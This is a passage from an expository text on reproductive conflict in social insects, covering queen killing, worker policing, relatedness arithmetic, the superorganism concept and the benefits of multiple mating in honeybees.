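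According to the leading hypothesis, described in *Epigenetic modifications and their relation to caste and sex determination*, genes and environment together affect the hormone that directs a larva's development, so a larva's "choice" need not involve a decision. The model concerns only how common a tendency to develop in a particular way should become.

Workers kill most surplus queens soon after the queens emerge or drive them out of the nest. *Stingless bee classification and biology* adds that workers sometimes imprison young queens in cells made of wax and resin or in empty storage pots.

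The honeybee figures show how much control over food matters. Honeybee larvae have more reason than *Melipona* larvae to become queens, because they are less closely related to their sisters, yet almost none do. Wenseleers and Ratnieks conclude that many insect workers may be "oppressed rather than genuinely altruistic". Little visible conflict can therefore mean that colony members have little opportunity to compete, even when their interests differ greatly.

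Some larvae get around this control. In some stingless bees, a larva can tunnel into the next cell, eat the food there and become a queen. In *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae develop into dwarf queens on a worker's ration. Strassmann and Queller report that only 0.6% of the bees reared in worker-sized cells become dwarf queens, but these make up 86% of all queens reared. Workers kill dwarf queens more readily than they kill full-sized ones, but dwarfs still account for 22% of the queens that go on to breed.

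### Who takes over from a breeder

Workers normally need their queen alive, because only she can produce more workers and young queens. In wasps and bumblebees whose colonies last a single season, workers no longer need her near the end, when the colony is rearing males. If she dies then, the workers can lay all the remaining male eggs. A worker whose mother mated once gains even from eggs that other workers lay, because she is more closely related to a full sister's son (3/8) than to a brother (1/4).

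Loope (2015), in *Queen killing is linked to high worker-worker relatedness in a social wasp*, studied why workers kill their queen in the wasp *Dolichovespula arenaria*. People rarely see this happen, so he filmed colonies continuously (UC Riverside, *study spells out why some insects kill their mothers*, 2015). Queens of this species usually mate once or twice, and workers killed them mainly in colonies where the workers were closely related to each other.

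Queen killing was associated with uneven paternity as well as with the number of matings. If one of two males fathers 90% of a queen's daughters, the daughters' average relatedness is 0.66, compared with 0.5 when the males father equal shares. The association with uneven paternity suggests that relatedness matters, rather than some direct benefit of a second mating to the queen's survival. Loope takes this as evidence against the view, defended by Nowak and colleagues, that workers are merely extensions of the queen.

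Queen killing is harder to explain in an ant species whose colonies live for years. For *Queen execution in a monogynous ant* (2021), Giehr and Heinze collected 436 colonies of *Temnothorax crassispinus*, a species with one singly mated queen per colony. Of these, 320 contained a queen. Within six weeks, workers in 119 colonies had killed their queen or driven her out, in some cases biting off her legs or head. Four weeks after an attack, the typical colony had 69% of its larvae left, compared with 91% in colonies that still had a queen. The following year, colonies that had lost their queen this way produced a median of 94 males, and colonies with queens produced 47. But the queenless colonies could no longer produce new workers, and from the year after that they reared only males.

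Giehr and Heinze do not claim to know whether the killing is an adaptation. Attacked queens were not significantly less related to the workers than queens left alone, and the disturbance of being collected might have contributed to the attacks. But four years later, Giehr and Heinze again found freshly mutilated queens, this time in colonies that nobody had recently moved.

Workers waiting to inherit the breeding position can also do less work for the colony. The ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* has no queen caste, so one mated worker does the breeding. Four to six unmated workers rank just below her, do little work and threaten one another, and one of the top three takes over when she dies. Ratnieks and colleagues describe a model in which a worker benefits from idleness only if she ranks high enough to have a good chance of inheriting. A high-ranking worker may also benefit from overthrowing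 an ageing breeder before she herself drops in rank. Other workers sometimes hold a challenger down for days, after which she loses her rank.

Many colonies keep no reserve queen, perhaps because she might compete with the reigning one. Strassmann and Queller give the example of *Atta* leafcutter ants, whose nests can hold millions of workers but only one queen. When she dies, the workers stop rearing young, other fungi overrun the fungus gardens that feed the colony, and the nest collapses. A reserve queen could prevent this.

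The founding king and queen of a termite colony can have different interests in which offspring become reserve breeders. If the queen dies and the king mates with one of their ordinary daughters, the young get three-quarters of their genes from the king and only a quarter from the old queen. In some species, the queen avoids this loss by producing her replacements without sex. Daughters from her unfertilised eggs carry only her genes, so when they mate with the king, the young still get half their genes from her.

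The queen's genetic share can even rise when the king is replaced. *The Longevity of Colonies of Fungus-Growing Termites* points out that a king cannot produce sons without sex, so a son who replaces him gets half his genes from the old queen. If that son mates with her asexually produced daughters, their offspring get 75% of their genes from her and 25% from the old king.

*Widespread occurrence of asexual reproduction in higher termites of the Termes group* (Hellemans, Dolejšová et al., 2019) lists six species then known to replace queens this way, from three separate lineages. The workers, soldiers and winged breeders still have two parents. The system probably benefits the colony too, since *Facultative parthenogenesis in the Ryukyu drywood termite Neotermes koshunensis* (Kobayashi and Miyaguni, 2016) notes that hundreds of asexual queens can increase the colony's egg production and preserve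 its genetic diversity. The founding queen gains her advantage without any fighting, partly at the expense of the king and of ordinary daughters who might have inherited the nest.

### Where the competition stops

Strassmann and Queller call insect colonies "divided organisms" because their members move about separately and do not have identical genes. Conflict within a colony is mostly over reproduction, whereas each bird in a flock pursues its own survival and reproduction, even at the others' expense. Ordinary animals also have internal conflict, since some stretches of DNA multiply within the genome at the body's expense. Strassmann and Queller therefore do not think that some remaining conflict rules out treating a colony as an organism.

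Even species with severe conflict over breeding cooperate in foraging, building and defence. Honeybees and *Leptothorax* ants choose new nest sites collectively, *Polybia* wasps coordinate their building, and army ants establish shared trails. Kin selection explains the difference, because more food or a safer nest lets the colony rear more young, which benefits every member related to them. Members have reason to disagree when one individual's young take the place of another's.

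Cooperation and conflict are not always easy to tell apart. When a stingless bee queen is about to lay an egg, workers crowd round the empty cell, rear up in front of her and fill the cell with food. They seal it after she has laid. Strassmann and Queller suggest that the bees may partly be contesting who gets to lay in the cell, even though the routine looks like precise teamwork. Far more workers gather than the job needs, and the queen is often aggressive towards them. The routine also differs considerably between species, which would be odd if it were just an efficient way of cooperating. We would expect such variation if queens and workers kept evolving new ways to outdo each other.

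## How workers stop each other from reproducing

A worker is more closely related to her own sons (1/2) than to the queen's (1/4), which gives her a reason to lay the unfertilised eggs that become males. Yet in honeybee colonies with a queen, only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son, mainly because workers destroy each other's eggs. Biologists call this worker policing.

Workers recognise another worker's egg by the hydrocarbons (waxy chemicals) on its surface. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* (Moore and Liebig, 2010) describes this in the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus*. An established queen's eggs carry certain short-chained hydrocarbons that are also on her body, and workers' eggs lack them. Workers in a large colony destroy eggs without these hydrocarbons, but they spare more of the workers' eggs if an experimenter has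 coated them with a queen's hydrocarbons.

Honeybees eat workers' eggs within hours, and some ants mutilate a nestmate they catch laying, according to *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004). *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 2008) reports that in other ants, attacks on a laying worker can make her ovaries shrink. A worker stopped in these ways has given up useful work for few or no sons, so over many generations selection favours workers who do not try to lay.

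Queens also police, mostly in small colonies. A queen of the paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* kills up to 70% of the eggs her workers lay. Ratnieks points out in the lecture *Male Production* that one queen could not do this in a hive of up to 50,000 bees. Workers can still police effectively there, because a colony with more workers that could lay eggs also has more workers to stop them.

### When it pays to destroy another worker's egg

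*Evolution of worker policing* (2016) traces the theory to a 1984 paper by Starr, who argued that workers should rear each other's sons if the queen mated once, but only the queen's sons if she mated more than twice. Francis Ratnieks developed the argument into a 1988 model of how genes for policing spread.

A worker's relatedness to a sister's son is half her relatedness to the sister. Halving the average for sisters when the queen has k mates, 1/4 + 1/(2k), gives a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons:

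1/8 + 1/(4k)

A worker is, on average, as closely related to other workers' sons as to the queen's sons when the queen's effective number of mates, k, is 2. When k is higher, a worker gains by destroying another worker's egg if this makes room for one of the queen's.

| Queen's mates | Own son | Other workers' sons | Queen's sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
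| 10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

When the queen has mated with ten males, each worker does best if she lays eggs herself and stops everyone else from laying. Workers in a colony with several related queens can have the same incentive, because they are also less closely related to each other.

The other reason to police is that laying by workers can lower the colony's output, which matters even when the queen has mated once. Suppose a colony that polices rears 100 young queens and 100 males, all of them the queen's offspring. Weighted by their relatedness to a worker, they total 100 × 3/4 + 100 × 1/4 = 100. If the workers stop policing and all the males are other workers' sons, the total rises to 100 × 3/4 + 100 × 3/8 = 112.5, assuming output stays the same. If laying reduces output by 15%, the total falls to 95.6, so policing is better. Policing is better whenever the loss exceeds about 11%,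 or about 2.4% if workers' sons would make up only a fifth of the males.

Such losses are plausible because laying workers spend time fighting over rank that they could have spent foraging or feeding larvae, and together they may lay more male eggs than the colony can rear. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, add that workers may mistakenly replace the queen's female eggs with their own. Policing can also shift the sex ratio in the workers' favor, since the eggs they destroy would all have become males, and destroying them leaves more food for sisters.

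Moore and Liebig found that policing in carpenter ants can change while relatedness stays the same. The queen mates once, so relatedness alone would not favour policing at any stage of the colony's life. They gave workers eggs from different sources and counted the survivors after 24 hours. In colonies of 60 to 80 workers, a median of 90% of the workers' eggs survived. In colonies of more than 1,000, none did, although the workers still spared their own queen's eggs.

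This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the idea that workers police each other because reproduction takes labour away from the colony. Losing labour harms a small colony most, so small colonies should police most. Moore and Liebig suggest that laying eggs would harm a small colony so much that its workers have no incentive to do it. They found no males in the young colonies and no workers with developed ovaries. The ants may also be unable to tell the eggs apart, because a young queen's eggs have almost the same surface chemistry as a worker's. Workers that policed strictly would then risk eating the eggs that the colony needs to grow.

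### What happens to a worker's egg in a beehive

Honeybees were a natural species in which to look for policing because their queens mate with 10 to 20 males. Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, moved eggs laid by queens and eggs laid by workers in queenless colonies into the large cells where honeybees rear males. They then placed the comb in another hive, behind a mesh that let workers through but kept the queen out. An hour later, many of the workers' eggs were gone and the queens' eggs remained. All 15 colonies in the study removed workers' eggs more often than queens' eggs.

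In experiments where researchers moved eggs, workers destroyed about 98% of workers' eggs but also about half of the queens'. Handling may have made the bees less tolerant of eggs in general. When researchers later followed eggs that nobody had moved, workers removed only 9.6% of the queen's eggs from male cells over two days, and the queen replaced most of them. Mistakes in policing therefore do lose the queen some eggs, but far fewer than the transfer experiments implied.

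In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) measured how often workers lay eggs when a queen is present. The study used four hives in which most workers carried a variant of an enzyme that their queen lacked. A fresh egg contains only its mother's form of the enzyme, so a test could identify eggs that the queen had not laid. Eight of the 413 male eggs collected at two-hour intervals could not have been the queen's. This was true of only four of the 1,549 eggs left overnight, as we would expect if workers were steadily removing eggs laid by other workers.

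Visscher also put 92 worker-laid eggs into two of the hives and counted them every 15 minutes. The bees removed about 2.6% of the remaining eggs per minute, which would eliminate half of them in 27 minutes. After correcting for these removals, and for workers whose eggs could not be distinguished from the queen's in the test, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of male eggs, though his data were consistent with anything from 4% to 14%. Only about one worker in 10,000 lays eggs, or three or four bees in a hive of this size.

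A worker-laid egg that survives the first hours must become safer, because if the bees kept removing these eggs at the same rate for the three days before hatching, practically no worker would have a son. Visscher suggests that the difference between worker-laid and queen-laid eggs may fade, or that workers may be less selective about older eggs. Workers treat the larvae from both kinds of egg alike.

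The usual figure of one worker's son per thousand males may not hold all year. Holmes and colleagues reported in 2013 that workers' sons can make up as much as 6.2% of males around the time colonies swarm, and no more than 2% afterwards. The queen still produces nearly all males during swarming, but the higher share of workers' sons suggests that policing is less complete when colonies reproduce.

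Christian Pirk and colleagues proposed instead that honeybees are only clearing out eggs that will not hatch. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject this explanation because workers do not remove dead eggs laid by a queen, and because workers' eggs are usually viable, since most queenless colonies rear a large batch of males from them.

### Whether relatedness explains who produces the males

Honeybees fit the relatedness prediction, but biologists had studied them partly because they expected that result. Hammond and Keller collected genetic data on a wider range of 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps), using only colonies that had a queen and species whose workers have ovaries. In 72% of the species, workers produced less than 10% of the males. They produced more than half of the males in only about 10% of the species.

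If relatedness explained these differences, workers should produce a larger share of the males in species where they are more closely related to each other's sons. Hammond and Keller found no significant association after allowing for the species' shared ancestry, and the trend was slightly in the opposite direction. In 43 of the 50 species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, but in 30 of those 43 they produced less than 10% of the males. Hammond and Keller concluded that differences in how much worker laying harms the colony were the main factor.

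They also found grounds for doubt in comparisons within species. In the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica*, workers police only when the queen has mated with several males, as the theory predicts. Four ant species contradicted this prediction, including *Formica exsecta*, whose workers kill many of their brothers when the queen has mated once. These ants seem able to respond to relatedness within their colony, but they do not appear to do so when choosing whose sons to rear.

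Two years later, Ratnieks and Tom Wenseleers published a comparison of 109 species that reached the opposite conclusion. Workers' sons made up an average of 14% of males in 75 species where workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, and 0.14% in 15 species where the reverse was true. Workers policed in all seven species of the second kind with behavioural records, but in only seven of 34 species where relatedness did not favour policing. Both associations remained highly significant after allowing for shared ancestry.

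The disagreement probably arose in large part because Hammond and Keller had at most seven species in which relatedness favours policing. Some of these were close relatives, such as the honeybees, which may all have inherited a habit from one ancestor and so add little independent evidence. Their main test compared species where relatedness favours workers' sons with those where it favours the queen's, and it had only three independent comparisons. Their other test looked for a gradual effect across all 50 species and had a good chance of detecting a large one. But in most of those species relatedness favours workers' sons, and among them differences in how much workers' laying harms the colony could easily hide a weaker effect of relatedness.

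The two sets of results are compatible on the main points. Policing is nearly universal where relatedness favours it, but it also occurs in a minority of species where relatedness does not. An average of 14% is low for species in which workers would gain from rearing each other's sons if laying had no drawbacks. The larger study reported that much variation remained unexplained, and Hammond and Keller did not claim that kinship was unimportant.

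Individual wasp species show the same mixture. Queens of the yellowjacket *Vespula rufa* mate with few males, and *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* found that a significant share of the species' males were workers' sons, as relatedness predicts. Queens of the hornet *Vespa crabro* also usually mate once, yet workers police one another and the queen produces all the males. In the tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, both the queen and the workers police, as Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks describe in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris* (2005). Policing even occurs in a clonal ant, where workers have no reason based on relatedness to prefer one male to another.

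### Kinship or enforcement

To judge how much policing contributes, we need to know how many workers would lay if nobody stopped them. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate this for a colony in which e workers lay and do no other work while w workers keep the colony going. Let r_s, r_f and r_m be a worker's relatedness to her own sons, to her sisters and to the average male in the colony. If she switches from working to laying, two things change:

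- Her sons replace a share 1/e of the males, which gains her (r_s − r_m)/e.
- The colony becomes less productive by a share 1/w and rears fewer young queens and males, which costs her (r_f + r_m)/w.

The gain and the cost balance when the laying share of the workforce is

e/(e + w) = (r_s − r_m)/(r_f + r_s)

In a large colony without policing, nearly all the males are workers' sons. The usual halving for males then does not apply, as in the calculation for *Melipona* larvae, so r_s is 1 and r_m equals r_f. The formula for the predicted share of laying workers simplifies to (1 − R)/(1 + R), where R is the relatedness between workers. This gives 14% if the queen has one mate, 33% if she has two and 54% if she has ten.

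Kinship alone would therefore keep most workers from laying when the queen has mated once, but fewer than half of them in a honeybee colony. Policing removes almost all of the gain from laying, while the colony still loses the laying worker's labour. A honeybee worker who replaces a brother with a son gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in relatedness. If other workers destroy 98% of her eggs, her expected gain falls to 0.005 per egg. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) showed that this can explain why so few workers in many species try to lay, which biologists call acquiescence.

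*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) tested this by comparing nine wasp species and the honeybee. For each species, the comparison used figures on how many of the workers' eggs the queen or nestmates killed, how closely related the workers were, and how many workers laid eggs with and without a queen.

While the queen was alive, fewer workers laid eggs in the species with more effective policing. More workers laid in species where they were more closely related, which is the reverse of what Hamilton's rule alone would suggest. Milius reports in Science News that the researchers concluded policing does more than family ties to prevent laying in these species. They explain the pattern by saying that policing tends to be strictest where relatedness is low.

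Policing normally stops when a colony has no queen, and workers in queenless colonies laid less where they were more closely related. Nowak and colleagues did not accept this pattern as a test of the theory. In honeybees, about 40% of workers lay eggs in a queenless colony, compared with 0.01% to 0.1% in a colony with a queen. The 40% is reasonably close to the 54% that the formula gives for a colony without policing.

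This is the best evidence that enforcement, rather than kinship alone, keeps nearly all workers sterile in species such as the honeybee. The evidence is limited because it is observational and covers only ten species. Losing a queen also affects more than policing, since workers can no longer rear new sisters indefinitely and so have less to gain from working, which may explain part of the rise in laying. Among colonies with a queen, where this problem does not arise, stricter policing still went with less laying.

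Kinship remains part of the explanation even where workers enforce sterility, because relatedness helps determine whether selection favours policing. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* notes that single mating by queens favours workers who give up laying voluntarily but works against policing by other workers. More frequent mating has the opposite effects. Honeybees seem to have reached near-total sterility through policing. To compare AI copies to a honeybee colony, we therefore have to ask both what plays the part of relatedness and whether anything keeps a copy from gaining by working against the others.

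Policing probably did not give rise to colony life. Richard Alexander proposed in 1974 that parents forced their young to become helpers, for example by underfeeding them. Ratnieks and Wenseleers found little evidence for this. Today's simpler societies do use force, but most of their methods make sense only in an established colony. Ratnieks and Wenseleers also argue that eusociality would be more common if coercion were enough to produce it. Parents and siblings would both benefit from forcing an animal to help, and an animal that could rear full siblings as productively as its own young would have no reason to resist.

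### How policing fails

Policing depends on workers being able to tell eggs laid by other workers from eggs laid by the queen. In rare "anarchistic" honeybee colonies, many workers' sons survive even though the queen is alive, because other workers do not remove the eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers raise the possibility that these eggs carry chemicals resembling those on a queen's eggs.

Chaline (2004) studied a naturally occurring anarchistic colony in which about half of the groups of full sisters produced males. Workers whose eggs escaped policing gained sons, but most of their nestmates ended up rearing the sons of half-sisters instead of brothers, to whom they were more closely related. The workers as a whole therefore lost inclusive fitness.

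Some workers of the Asian honeybees *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana* avoid policing by laying their eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen. The host workers have stopped removing workers' eggs so that they can rear their own sons, and they rear some of the intruders' sons as well. Bumblebee workers sometimes avoid policing by killing a queen who eats their eggs.

Honeybee workers usually stop destroying each other's eggs after their colony loses its queen and fails to rear another. There are no longer any queen's sons to make room for, so destroying workers' eggs would only leave the colony with fewer males. The workers rear a last batch of males before the colony dies out. They still do some work, but they lay more eggs than they can raise and waste time fighting each other.

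The switch does not always happen. In *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)*, Châline, Martin and Ratnieks describe a colony that kept policing although 12.6% of its workers had active ovaries and laid many eggs. The workers were trying to reproduce while preventing each other from doing so, even though policing was no longer useful because the colony had no other way to leave descendants.

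### Whether queen pheromones control workers or inform them

Queens give off pheromones, chemicals that affect the behaviour or bodies of their nestmates, and workers tend to lay fewer eggs when a queen is present. Biologists have disagreed about why. One view is that the pheromones control workers by suppressing their ovaries, even when laying would benefit the workers. The other is that the pheromones signal that the colony has a fertile queen, and workers respond by laying less because laying would not benefit them while she is there.

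The control view has a theoretical weakness. If a pheromone made workers act against their own interests, selection would favour workers who were insensitive to it, and queens could keep control only by evolving new chemicals. A signal that a fertile queen is present can last without this contest because, where policing is strict, a worker who ignores it wastes her effort on eggs that other workers will eat.

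Moore and Liebig report that the hydrocarbons on an insect's body reliably indicate its fertility in ants, bees, wasps and termites of more than 28 genera. The queen's characteristic blend also becomes stronger as she lays more eggs. This is consistent with an honest signal, but it doesn't rule out a chemical that controls her workers, because a more fertile queen might produce more of that too.

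Workers' reactions to the same chemicals depend on their own situation. When Moore and Liebig introduced established carpenter ant queens into unfamiliar colonies, workers from large colonies attacked two of nine, while workers from young colonies attacked all nine. The queens were the same in both tests, so the difference lay in the workers. Because the experiment measured aggression rather than egg-laying, it gives only indirect evidence about whether a queen can suppress workers' ovaries.

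If a queen's aggression or chemicals stopped workers from reproducing, workers should produce more of the males in bigger colonies, where she should reach fewer of them. Hammond and Keller found no such relationship. They inferred that direct suppression by the queen is unlikely to be the general explanation, except perhaps in species with very few workers. Biologists thought the queen's pheromone kept workers sterile in the hornet until experiments by Kevin Foster and colleagues showed that the workers were policing each other.

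Research suggests that the number of queens and the presence of young also matter. *Worker Survival and Egg Production—But Not Transcriptional Activity—Respond to Queen Number* (2025) compared colonies of the ant *Tapinoma magnum* and found that workers living with one queen had more developing eggs in their ovaries than workers living with several. Either view could explain this, because several queens may give off more pheromone and may also signal more clearly that the colony doesn't need workers' eggs.

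In the bumblebee *Bombus impatiens*, worker reproduction depends on the brood (the colony's eggs, larvae and pupae) as well as the queen. *Gyne production is regulated by the brood in a social bee* (2025) reports that the queen's secretion reduces worker reproduction only in combination with brood. The brood also has effects of its own, with young larvae reducing egg-laying by workers and pupae increasing it.

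## When a colony can be treated as a single agent

Worker policing almost stops honeybee workers from having sons, but it does not make their interests identical. Biologists still often describe a honeybee colony as if it had aims, such as storing enough honey for the winter. To know whether this is more than a figure of speech, they need to define what it would mean for a colony to have a goal.

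*Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) uses a definition from economics, in which an agent chooses among possible strategies in pursuit of an objective. It treats the colony as the agent, all aspects of its members' bodies and behaviour as the strategy, and reproducing as much as possible as the objective. On this definition, a colony has a goal if natural selection changes colonies as though each were trying to maximise its own reproduction.

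No ant has to know about the goal, and the colony may fall well short of it. Biologists reason the same way about a single animal when they say its eyes are for seeing. Under this definition, a feature that helps the colony counts as a colony adaptation only if it evolved because colonies with that feature reproduced more.

### Selection between colonies and within them

Whether selection works like this depends on how much of it happens inside colonies. The Price equation, which gave the derivation of Hamilton's rule its starting point, can separate the two levels. Let p and w be an individual's score for a gene variant and its number of offspring, as before, and let P and W be the averages for its colony. If the population stays the same size, so that the average w is 1, then

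change in average p = Cov(W, P) + average of Cov(w, p) within each colony

The first term is selection between colonies, which is positive when colonies with more of the variant reproduce more. The second is selection within colonies, which is negative when carriers of the variant reproduce less than their nestmates.

In a hypothetical species whose members each carry one set of genes, two colonies have four members each. Three members of the first colony and one member of the second carry a variant that makes them help the whole colony, so members average 1.2 offspring in the first and 0.8 in the second. But in both colonies, a carrier has 0.4 fewer offspring than a nestmate without the variant. Selection between the colonies raises the share of carriers by 5 percentage points and selection within them lowers it by 7.5, so carriers fall from 50% of the population to 47.5%.

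If carriers had only 0.2 fewer offspring than their nestmates, their share would rise to 51.25%. If they had just as many, it would rise to 55%. Someone who considered only how well the colonies reproduced would predict 55% in all three cases, and would be right only when there was no selection within colonies.

A positive first term does not show that the members of a group work together. If some groups happen to contain more animals with good eyesight, those groups may reproduce more even if the animals ignore one another. *Group Selection* (Gardner, 2017) describes an alternative, contextual analysis, which counts only the effect of the group's character on each individual's fitness. Gardner and Grafen object that this method can detect group selection even when all groups reproduce equally. They prefer Price's version because its first term is the part of selection that can produce colony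 adaptations.

### Clones and colonies without internal competition

Gardner and Grafen checked whether statements about how well colonies reproduce translate correctly into statements about gene variants, and set out six such correspondences. If some colonies reproduce better than others, each variant should spread or decline according to its covariance with colony reproduction. If all colonies reproduce equally well, selection should not change how common any variant is. No new variant should be able to spread if the colonies are already reproducing as well as possible, but some new variant should be able to if they all fall equally short. Conversely, if selection is changing nothing and would favour no new variant, every colony should be reproducing as well as possible.

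If all six hold, a biologist can work out what selection favours by asking what would help the colony. All six hold for clonal colonies. Members of a clone have the same score, so there is no selection within the colony, no matter which members breed. Gardner and Grafen found no mathematical difference in this respect between a clonal group and a single organism, although their model leaves out new mutations.

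The result is weaker for colonies whose members differ genetically but cannot compete, meaning that every member has the same expected number of offspring. Workers can still be sterile if, for example, all members start with the same chance of becoming the breeder. There is again no selection within the colony, but only four of the six correspondences hold, because a better colony may need a particular mixture of genes. Suppose a new variant improves nest defence, but only when at least half the colony carries it. While the variant is rare, a carrier will usually be the only one in its colony, so the variant brings no benefit and does not spread. A population can therefore stop changing while its colonies are still worse than they could be.

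When colony members differ genetically and also compete to reproduce, none of the six is guaranteed. The colony may still forage or build very well, but we can no longer assume that selection favours whatever would help it. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* re-examines these conditions and argues that the links between selection and optimisation can be understood in two ways, with different implications. Exactly which colonies count as single agents may therefore depend on which one a biologist adopts.

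No real species is likely to be entirely free of selection within colonies. Gardner and Grafen still think the idea is useful, because biologists treat an ordinary animal as a single agent despite some conflict among its genes. They suggest doing the same for a colony when internal selection has a negligible effect on how the colony develops and behaves. They consider the honeybee a good candidate because its policing is nearly complete, but say most species clearly do not qualify.

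Policing itself cannot be a colony adaptation in their sense. A colony with competing members becomes a single agent only after something has suppressed the competition, so we can't explain the suppression by saying the colony needed it. Policing in honeybees may make the colony more productive, but it can spread because it increases each worker's own inclusive fitness.

### One breeding queen and sterile workers

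Gardner and Grafen treated all members of a group as the same kind of individual, which fits a colony with a queen and workers poorly. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2025) models a colony with one queen and any number of sterile workers. Since only the queen passes on genes, there can be no selection within the colony.

All six correspondences hold in this model, whether the colony's characteristics depend on the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both. When only the queen's genes matter, the workers are in effect extensions of her body, as Nowak and colleagues described them. Twyman and Gardner include this case to explore the logic and do not consider it realistic.

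When the workers' genes matter, relatedness comes in. A variant that makes workers build a better nest cannot reach the next generation through the workers themselves. It spreads only if queens whose workers carry it tend to carry it too. If the workers' genes alone determine how the colony turns out, then

change in average p = s × r × Var(p among queens)

where s measures how strongly colony reproduction rises with the workers' scores, and r is the relatedness between the queen and her workers. If r is zero, selection cannot act on the workers' genes at all, however much the colony would benefit. If r is positive, any variant that makes the colony reproduce more will spread. Reducing r from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the change ten times slower but does not reverse it.

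Hamilton's rule leads to the same conclusion. A sterile worker has no offspring to give up, so c is zero and rb > c holds for any positive relatedness if the help does some good.

The relatedness in this result is between the queen and her workers, not among the workers. A honeybee queen is the mother of all her workers, so she is related to each of them by 1/2 however many males she mates with. Extra mates make the workers less closely related to one another, but this affects the result only if the workers can still breed.

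If workers can lay eggs, or if the colony has several breeding queens, selection within the colony returns and all six correspondences fail. Twyman and Gardner report that biologists have found a single queen with a complete monopoly on reproduction only in some stingless bees and some ants. Ant colonies fairly often have several breeding queens, and even the honeybee does not strictly qualify, because a few sons of workers survive policing.

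Even fully sterile workers can disagree with the queen about how many males to rear, as Gardner and Grafen point out. The sterile-worker model leaves this conflict out because it does not distinguish males from females. Twyman and Gardner acknowledge the gap and add that such conflict can damage even those features of a colony that the queen and workers agree on. Worker sterility is therefore not enough to make a colony a single agent, nor is it necessary, since a colony of clones can be one without it.

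### How colonies begin and how they stay united

High relatedness and sterility matter at different stages. Relatedness matters most when eusociality is first evolving, because daughters can still leave and breed. This is why lifetime monogamy could be so important then. Twyman and Gardner's model starts with a colony that already has sterile workers, so it describes the consequences of sterility, not its origin.

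Once workers can no longer breed, a fall in relatedness does not make them better off leaving the colony. Selection can favour queens that mate with several males if this helps their colonies reproduce, for example by giving each queen enough sperm to produce a larger workforce. This fits the sequence Hughes and colleagues reconstructed, in which frequent mating by queens came late.

Honeybees are an intermediate case because their workers are not completely sterile, but policing keeps competition among them very small. A colony can therefore be highly united even though its workers are mostly half-sisters.

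### What honeybees gain from many fathers

A honeybee queen could get all the sperm she needs from one male, and every extra mating takes time and exposes her to predators. If selection on honeybees acts mainly through the success of whole colonies, colonies with many fathers should do better than colonies with one. Researchers can test this by artificially inseminating queens.

Thomas Seeley and David Tarpy tested resistance to American foulbrood, a deadly bacterial disease of bee larvae. *Queen bee promiscuity boosts hive health* (2006) describes how Tarpy inseminated queens with sperm from either one drone (a male bee) or ten, so that a colony's workers had either one father or ten. Seeley then sprayed the brood of 25 one-father colonies and 24 ten-father colonies with water containing the bacterium's spores. Several months later, the disease had affected the ten-father colonies significantly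 less. The published paper, *Queen promiscuity lowers disease within honeybee colonies*, also reports that the ten-father colonies were stronger.

Tarpy and Seeley also followed 20 colonies that were exposed to diseases naturally, a less severe test than spraying colonies with spores. Four-fifths of them contracted at least one brood disease. Chalkbrood, a fungal disease of larvae, and brood disease in general were less severe in the colonies with ten fathers. This is probably because bees with different fathers differ in resistance, so an infection that kills some of the larvae is less likely to kill most of them.

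*Genetic Diversity May Be the Key to New Honey Bee Colony Success* (Mattila and Seeley, 2007) compared how well genetically mixed and genetically uniform colonies established themselves after swarming. The mixed colonies had 15 fathers each and the uniform ones had one. All started with workforces of similar potential.

| Measure | Mixed colonies compared with uniform colonies |
|---|---|
| Comb built within two weeks | 30% more |
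| Food stored within two weeks | 39% more |
| Foraging within two weeks | 27–78% more |
| Population at the end of summer | five times as large |
| Males reared by the end of summer | eight times as many |
| Survival through the winter | about 25%, compared with none |

The differences grew because a colony that collects more food early can rear more workers, who then collect more food. The mixed colonies also gained weight faster during the short periods when nectar was plentiful. All the uniform colonies had starved by December.

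The winter figures are the least certain. National Geographic's *Genetic diversity gives honeybees an edge* reports that the experiment used only 21 queens, so the quarter of mixed colonies that survived can be no more than a few. That survival rate is also close to normal, since only about 20% of new colonies around Ithaca, New York, where the researchers worked, develop fast enough to survive their first winter. The experiment therefore shows how badly a honeybee colony does without its usual diversity, rather than how to produce an unusually successful one.

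Diversity helps a colony partly because workers with different fathers can respond differently to the same conditions. *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (2004) found that temperatures around the brood tended to be more stable in colonies with several fathers. Workers cool the nest by fanning their wings, and their genes affect the temperature at which each one starts. If they all started at the same temperature, they could cool the nest too much. With varied thresholds, a few bees start fanning after a small rise in temperature, and more join in after a larger one.

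Diversity also helps with finding food. In another experiment, Mattila and Seeley moved colonies to an unfamiliar place. By the end of the first day, colonies whose workers had several fathers were foraging farther from the hive than colonies whose workers had only one. A minority of the fathers in these mixed colonies produced most of the scouts. Since some males' daughters rarely scout, a queen with many mates is more likely to have some daughters who do than a queen with only one.

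The benefits of multiple mating may continue beyond a queen's usual number of mates, which averages about 12. In *Honey Bee Colonies Headed by Hyperpolyandrous Queens Have Improved Brood Rearing Efficiency*, Delaplane, Pietravalle and colleagues (2015) inseminated queens with sperm from 15, 30 or 60 males. Colonies with 30 or 60 fathers produced more brood per bee than those with 15, and fewer of their samples contained parasitic *Varroa* mites. Average relatedness between workers falls only from 0.28 to 0.26 over this range, so additional fathers can bring more genetic variety with almost no further loss of relatedness.

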